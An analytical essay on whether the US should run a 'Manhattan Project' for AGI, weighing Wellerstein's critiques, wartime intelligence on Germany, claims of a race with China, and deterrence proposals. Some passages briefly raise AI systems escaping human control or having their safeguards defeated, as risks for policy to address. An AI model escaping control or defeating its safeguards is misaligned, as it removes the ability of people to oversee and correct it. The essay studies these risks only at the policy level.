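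Wellerstein compares the Manhattan Project with more open ways of doing public science, but a government AGI programme would replace private work. If the US government did nothing, AGI development would stay with companies that keep trade secrets and answer mainly to their investors. Aschenbrenner argues that a government chain of command would be safer. He may be right, but only if the courts and Congress could check the programme, and the secrecy he expects would make that harder.

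The USCC's word "acquiring" doesn't settle who would control the result. The government could own a finished system, license it or buy access. Some policymakers are also considering government shareholdings in AI firms, which the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) examines partly as a way to spread the wealth that AI creates. A shareholding would give the public some of the profits without necessarily giving officials any control over the research.

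### Would anyone know when it was finished?

The Institute for Progress objects that the Manhattan Project had one goal, while the Genesis Mission has 26. A recent call for applications also listed 21 priority areas that only partly match those goals. The institute wants the department to choose a few goals with measurable results. One challenge already has measurable targets, which are to halve the time it takes to deploy nuclear reactors and cut their operating costs by more than half.

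The list is long partly for a political reason. Different laboratories work on different challenges, and members of Congress may resist a programme that leaves out their own state. The Manhattan Project's planners didn't have this problem, because few legislators knew what they were paying for. Some of the focus that people admire in the project may therefore have depended on the secrecy that Wellerstein criticises.

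An AGI programme would have a single goal, but possibly not a clear one. Ashutosh Jogalekar had raised this objection to the government's brain-mapping effort, and Martin and Halina applied it to AI, but it isn't Wellerstein's. The bomb makers knew that enough of the right material would explode if they packed it together tightly enough, so they could concentrate on how to do that. After the test in New Mexico, everyone on the project knew that the bomb had worked. AI researchers had no comparable theory of intelligence, and they didn't agree on how to recognise AGI.

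The point about theory looks weaker now than it did in 2019. That year, Martin and Halina quoted Ron Brachman's view that even an AI with the competence of a three-year-old would probably take a Manhattan Project. Companies have since built far more capable systems without first agreeing on what intelligence is. A lack of theory makes it harder to predict what a crash programme would achieve, but it doesn't prevent rapid progress.

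Success would still be hard to recognise under the USCC's own definition of AGI. The commissioners wrote that AGI would be at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain and would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second standard is higher, because an AI could match a competent professional in every field and still lose to the best mathematician or novelist. No finite set of tests could confirm that an AI had met it, although one failure would show that it had not. Officials could always find a remaining weakness if they wanted more money, or choose easier tests if they wanted to declare success.

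Congress could avoid much of this by writing specific tests into the law or the contracts. The programme would then have a clear end point, though passing the tests would not necessarily mean it had built AGI as the commission defined it. Even a perfect test would show only that the system worked, and Wellerstein also cares about whether there is still a good reason to use it. The explosion in New Mexico proved that the bomb worked, but not that officials still had a good reason to use it.

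Of Wellerstein's criticisms, mission creep applies most strongly to the USCC's proposal. The commissioners said that the United States should acquire AGI first, but did not say what it should do with it. Wellerstein complained in 2012 that the government kept expanding its nuclear complex after it had the bomb, until the complex was several times larger than anyone would have guessed. An AGI programme could grow in the same way even before reaching its goal, since nobody would agree on when it had succeeded.

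The commissioners had also put off planning for the consequences. When Axios asked about the danger of humans losing control of AGI, Kuiken said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese. He acknowledged the risks and said "we're gonna have to confront those issues". The wartime government similarly waited until May 1945 to appoint the Interim Committee. This is one of the easier faults to correct, because Congress could require planning for the consequences from the first day without slowing the research much.

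### "It only means scale and urgency"

Supporters of these programmes can reply that nobody is asking for press censorship or a hidden budget, and that "Manhattan Project" is just a figure of speech for a large and urgent national effort. People do often use it that way. *AI-for-Science*, from SCSP, a Washington group that works on technology competition, calls for a "Manhattan Project for the AI Era" and asks for national coordination and investment, led by the Energy Department. The USCC used the phrase "Manhattan Project-like", and its two specific requests were for money and priority.

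The phrase "Manhattan Project" worries some people. When the Energy Department used social media to call for a "new Manhattan Project" to win the AI race, Common Dreams' *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* objected that the original was a warning and not a blueprint. In March 2025, former Google head Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety warned about a global race to build superintelligence. *The problem with a Manhattan Project for AGI* (Nusca, 2025) reported their warning as an alarm over a "Manhattan Project" for AI.

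Wellerstein anticipated this reply in 2012, when he imagined a reader protesting that obviously no one means any of the bad parts and answered, "Oh, I know. That's the problem". He argued that using the phrase loosely misrepresents an unusual and somewhat dubious enterprise. It also hides what can happen when a government pours almost unlimited resources into one field, which is what people who use the phrase want it to do. Martin and Halina add that such comparisons give a new project the authority of a famous success, whether or not the project has earned it.

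The reply defeats some of the literal charges. It would be unfair to accuse the USCC of wanting to deceive Congress when it was asking Congress for a law. But the reply gives up most of the comparison with the Manhattan Project, and the name then adds little except a suggestion that the programme will succeed. If the commissioners meant a well-funded race under public contracts, they could have asked for an Apollo programme, which Kuiken mentioned alongside the Manhattan Project. They would still have had to say how much it would cost, who would control the AGI and who could stop the work.

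## Is there a threat that would justify an AGI crash programme?

At the end of his 2013 essay, Wellerstein allowed for another Manhattan Project only in conditions "in some way comparable" to those that produced the first. By this he meant "existential threats on the magnitude of those posed by the fear" that Germany was building a bomb. Even then, he added, the people in charge should know that the original was not a model of orderly or democratic government science.

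This comparable-threat condition specifies how grave the danger must be. A government applying it would also have to ask how strong the evidence is and whether a crash programme would reduce the danger. In 1942 no American official doubted that atomic bombs in Hitler's hands would be a catastrophe, but the evidence that he might get them was much weaker.

### What the Americans knew about Germany

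In *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, Wellerstein (2015) writes that American scientists' fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942, just as the United States moved from research to production. That June, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory at the University of Chicago, warned Vannevar Bush that the Germans might be dropping fission bombs on the United States in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. Compton had seen no intelligence about Germany. He assumed that German physicists were as able as American ones and knew the same things. He also wanted the American work to go faster, and the alarm helped his case, but Wellerstein thinks it was genuine and, at that point, arguably justified.

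German Army Ordnance had already decided against a full bomb programme a few months earlier. Wellerstein sees this as a judgement about resources and risk. The Germans expected to win the war soon without a bomb, and they feared an Allied bomb much less than the Allies feared a German one.

Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, argue that German officials could not have made an informed judgement, because none of their physicists had worked out how a bomb would function, whereas Frisch and Peierls had done so in Britain. An Army report of February 1942 praised plutonium as a possible explosive, but its technical chapters show that nobody had followed up the idea. Wellerstein credits the Germans with more understanding. In 1942 Army Ordnance estimated that a bomb would need between 10 and 100 kg of fissile uranium, which was about right.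 Physics World also reports evidence that Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, and his colleagues knew that a bomb would use fast neutrons and that plutonium could fuel one.

Both sides of this dispute agree that Germany had no bomb programme. Popp and colleagues put Germany's entire wartime nuclear budget at about 10 million marks, compared with 2 billion for the V-2 rocket. They conclude that Germany could not have built a uranium bomb, and might have made a few plutonium bombs only if it had begun an aggressive effort by about mid-1940. Compton's reasoning therefore failed on either account, whether the Germans knew roughly what the Americans knew and chose differently or had never done the necessary calculations.

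General Groves set up a group to gather intelligence on the German work only in late 1943, about a year after the Army had started its own programme. By the end of 1943 the British had concluded that the German project was going nowhere. They had a spy in Germany, the chemist Paul Rosbaud. They could follow Heisenberg's movements all too easily, and they saw no sign of the factories a bomb would need. In January 1944 Groves agreed that a German bomb was unlikely, but he refused to treat this as settled while any evidence pointed the other way. Wellerstein observes that the uncertainty was convenient for Groves, because even a remote chance of a German bomb could justify nearly anything.

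The Americans could have learned more from published research. German journals printed some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many of them by scientists whom a bomb project would have needed. Peierls followed this literature in Britain for the first few years of the war and concluded that Germany had no crash programme. Popp and colleagues think that the Americans probably never studied it systematically. In March 1944 Oppenheimer wrote to a project security officer about one German paper. Taken at face value, it suggested that the Germans were far behind, but he warned that its authors might be feigning ignorance.

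Officials gradually stopped describing the work as a race. In February 1944 Secretary of War Henry Stimson told a few members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with Germany. That June he told some of the same people that it had been in one earlier. In November the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, who was searching captured laboratories and documents in Europe, reported that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British delegation, left Los Alamos because he saw no further purpose in staying. No other scientist there did the same, and the work went on with Japan as the target.

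This history makes Wellerstein's condition hard to use, because the fear he takes as his standard was both reasonable and mistaken. If a reasonable fear is enough, almost any capable rival could justify a crash programme, since Compton's fear rested only on the existence of good German physicists. If the danger has to be real, even the Manhattan Project wouldn't have met the condition. In *Historical thoughts on Michael Frayn’s Copenhagen*, Wellerstein (2016) calls the popular story of a close race with the Nazis an insidious kind of false history, because people use it to avoid moral questions about the American side. Anyone who cites the feared Nazi bomb to justify a new crash programme risks repeating that story.

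A more workable reading is that officials must keep applying the test after the programme begins. They can't always wait for certainty, and starting was defensible given what the Americans knew in 1942. By 1944 they knew much more, but Popp and colleagues think the project had become so large that stopping was out of the question. For the test to restrain anyone, some body outside the programme would need access to the intelligence and the authority to end the work. Secrecy prevented Congress from doing this during the war.

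### Is China racing to AGI?

In the USCC commissioners' argument, China is the threat that Germany was in 1942. Michael Kuiken told Axios it was critical for the United States to reach AGI first. He had urged his fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than expected. Randall Schriver said he worried more that the United States would be complacent while China surged ahead.

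Some history supports Kuiken's advice. American experts thought the Soviet Union would probably not have an atomic bomb before 1953, but it tested one in August 1949. However, his advice has the same weakness as Groves's reply to the British. If officials should assume the worst whatever the intelligence agencies find, no evidence could persuade them that a race was unnecessary.

The USCC's 2024 report contains very little evidence that China was trying to build AGI. Its 793 pages mention AGI only a handful of times, always in connection with the recommendation that the United States race to build it. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but the report gives no support for that claim. China's 2017 national plan for AI does aim to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and its targets include an industry worth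 a trillion yuan and a fuller system of AI laws and ethical rules. A country could meet all of these ambitious aims without building AGI. But a public plan from 2017 is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately want today, so it can't show that China isn't racing.

Americans misjudged a race again after the war. In the late 1950s officials and politicians warned of a "missile gap", believing that the Soviet Union was building long-range missiles much faster than the United States. The claim helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a large American build-up. In 1961 a secret intelligence estimate found that the Soviets had four such missiles in place, when the United States had about forty. As with the atomic bomb, able people sincerely believed that they were racing a totalitarian enemy, and their efforts hastened the arrival of a dangerous weapon. *Fear of China's AI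 Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) compares this episode to AI and argues that people who fear China will win if the United States slows down have misread China's capabilities.

Other analysts think that Americans underestimate China. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) warns that American debates concentrate on chips, cloud computing and the most advanced models, where the United States is strong, and neglect raw materials, 6G networks and the devices that run AI outside data centres, where China could capture much of the market. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) credits China with investing in talent and funding research steadily. These may be good reasons to spend more on American science and industry. But losing market share isn't a danger comparable to a Nazi atomic bomb, and steady funding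 is nearly the opposite of a crash programme.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that some people who promote the idea of a race are sincere, while others want government contracts, lighter regulation or returns on their investments. It quotes Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, on what she calls an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". A self-interested warning can still be true, as Compton's might have been, but these motives make the number of people repeating the warning poor evidence for it.

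China and the United States also talk to each other, unlike the United States and Germany in 1942. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, wrote that Presidents Trump and Xi were expected to continue a dialogue on AI at that month's summit in Shenzhen. Talks don't prove good intentions, but they give each government a way to learn about the other's plans, and Compton had no such way to learn about Germany's.

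On the available evidence, China is a serious competitor that wants to lead in AI, but nobody has publicly shown that it has a crash programme to build AGI. This evidence is weaker than the comparable-threat condition seems to require, though not much weaker than the evidence Compton had.

### Could a race create the danger?

The threat also depends on how much the United States would lose by coming second. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that the Second World War would surely have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had developed the bomb first. It finds it less clear that being first mattered as much in the Cold War. The Soviet Union got the bomb four years after the United States and still became the other nuclear superpower. For China's progress to pose a threat like the feared Nazi bomb, AGI would have to give its first owner an advantage that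 nobody else could overcome.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, grant that premise and argue that it counts against racing. They assume, as a supporter of a race might, that artificial superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments act rationally to survive. On these assumptions, a government that expected to fall permanently behind would have a strong reason to attack before its rival finished. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race would raise the risks of war between great powers, loss of human control over the technology, and damage to liberal democracy.

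Katzke and Futerman also argue that the two countries face a trust dilemma, rather than the prisoner's dilemma commonly assumed. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would be better off if neither did. In a trust dilemma, each side's best outcome is for both to hold back, and it races only because it expects the other to. Holding back together can be better than winning if the winner might start a war or lose control of its AGI.

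The difference affects how much the evidence about China matters. In a prisoner's dilemma, the United States should race whatever China intends, and assuming the worst, as Kuiken advises, does little harm. In a trust dilemma, following that advice could start a race that neither country wanted. Katzke and Futerman think cooperation is achievable, but it would depend on each government being able to check what the other was doing. If the United States stopped and couldn't tell whether China had, it would be taking a large risk.

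The wartime programme didn't carry this risk in the same way. The United States was already at war with Germany, and the Germans never took an American bomb seriously enough to race for one. If the United States launched a public programme to reach AGI first, China would know about it from the day Congress debated it. Chinese officials could reason as Compton did, and assume that a capable rival was doing what they feared. Keeping the programme secret might delay that reaction, but if China discovered it, the secrecy would look like a sign of hostile intent.

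In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed an alternative based on deterrence, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. States can already threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project, for instance by cyberattack. They hope this threat would discourage any country from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence. If they are right, an American crash programme would be an obvious target for sabotage.

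*Against racing to AGI* (2025) prefers deterrence to a race because deterrence would slow both sides down, but warns that it could lead to military escalation. If companies and governments protected their AI projects well against hackers and saboteurs, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike. The paper also doubts that deterrence could stop progress permanently. The two countries already have a dispute over Taiwan that could turn into a war, and according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to do so.

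These are all theories about how governments would behave, and they don't prove that a race would end in war. But they do show that supporters can't justify a crash programme just by pointing to how powerful AGI would be, because the more decisive the advantage, the more reason China would have to prevent the United States from getting it.

### When AI itself is the threat

Some people are more afraid of AI than of China. Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies to the American president, who alone can order a nuclear strike. These few executives decide whether to release models that malicious users could use to make biological weapons or attack vital infrastructure. Other people fear that an AI system could escape human control altogether. Such a danger could be as grave as the feared Nazi bomb.

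If the danger comes from AGI, building it sooner is an odd way to reduce it. The usual defence is that a less careful country would otherwise build it first, which depends on whether China is racing. Common Dreams dismisses this defence as an "illusion that safety lies in outpacing our rivals". That goes too far, since a careful developer with a long lead could use some of that time to work on safety. But a crash programme is a poor way to get that benefit, because its managers have accepted a high risk of failure to save time. Gibbons draws nearly the opposite lesson from the nuclear comparison, arguing that the US government needs space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

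Others have called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety, a large and urgent effort to make powerful AI controllable. This fits Wellerstein's condition better than a race to AGI does, because it would address the danger directly. It would also be easier to defend if the fear proved mistaken, since unnecessary safety research would mostly waste money, while an unnecessary race could leave the world with a dangerous technology years early.

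Secrecy would suit such a programme badly. The Army wanted to keep its methods from Germany, but a method for controlling AI protects people only if the companies and governments building AI use it, including those in China. Outside researchers would also need to check it for flaws. The programme might still have to withhold some findings, such as ways to defeat a model's safeguards or make models more capable. That would call for reviewing particular results rather than hiding the whole programme from Congress.

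Haste is easier to justify for safety research, because it is of little use if it arrives after the systems it was meant to control. The government could pay for several approaches at once, as the Army did with uranium. But officials would be under pressure to declare a method safe on schedule, and a false assurance could encourage companies to release a system they would otherwise hold back. The programme could also drift into building powerful models, because safety researchers need to study them and the government might give them large computers to do so. If officials later believed China was ahead, they would already have the staff and equipment for a race.
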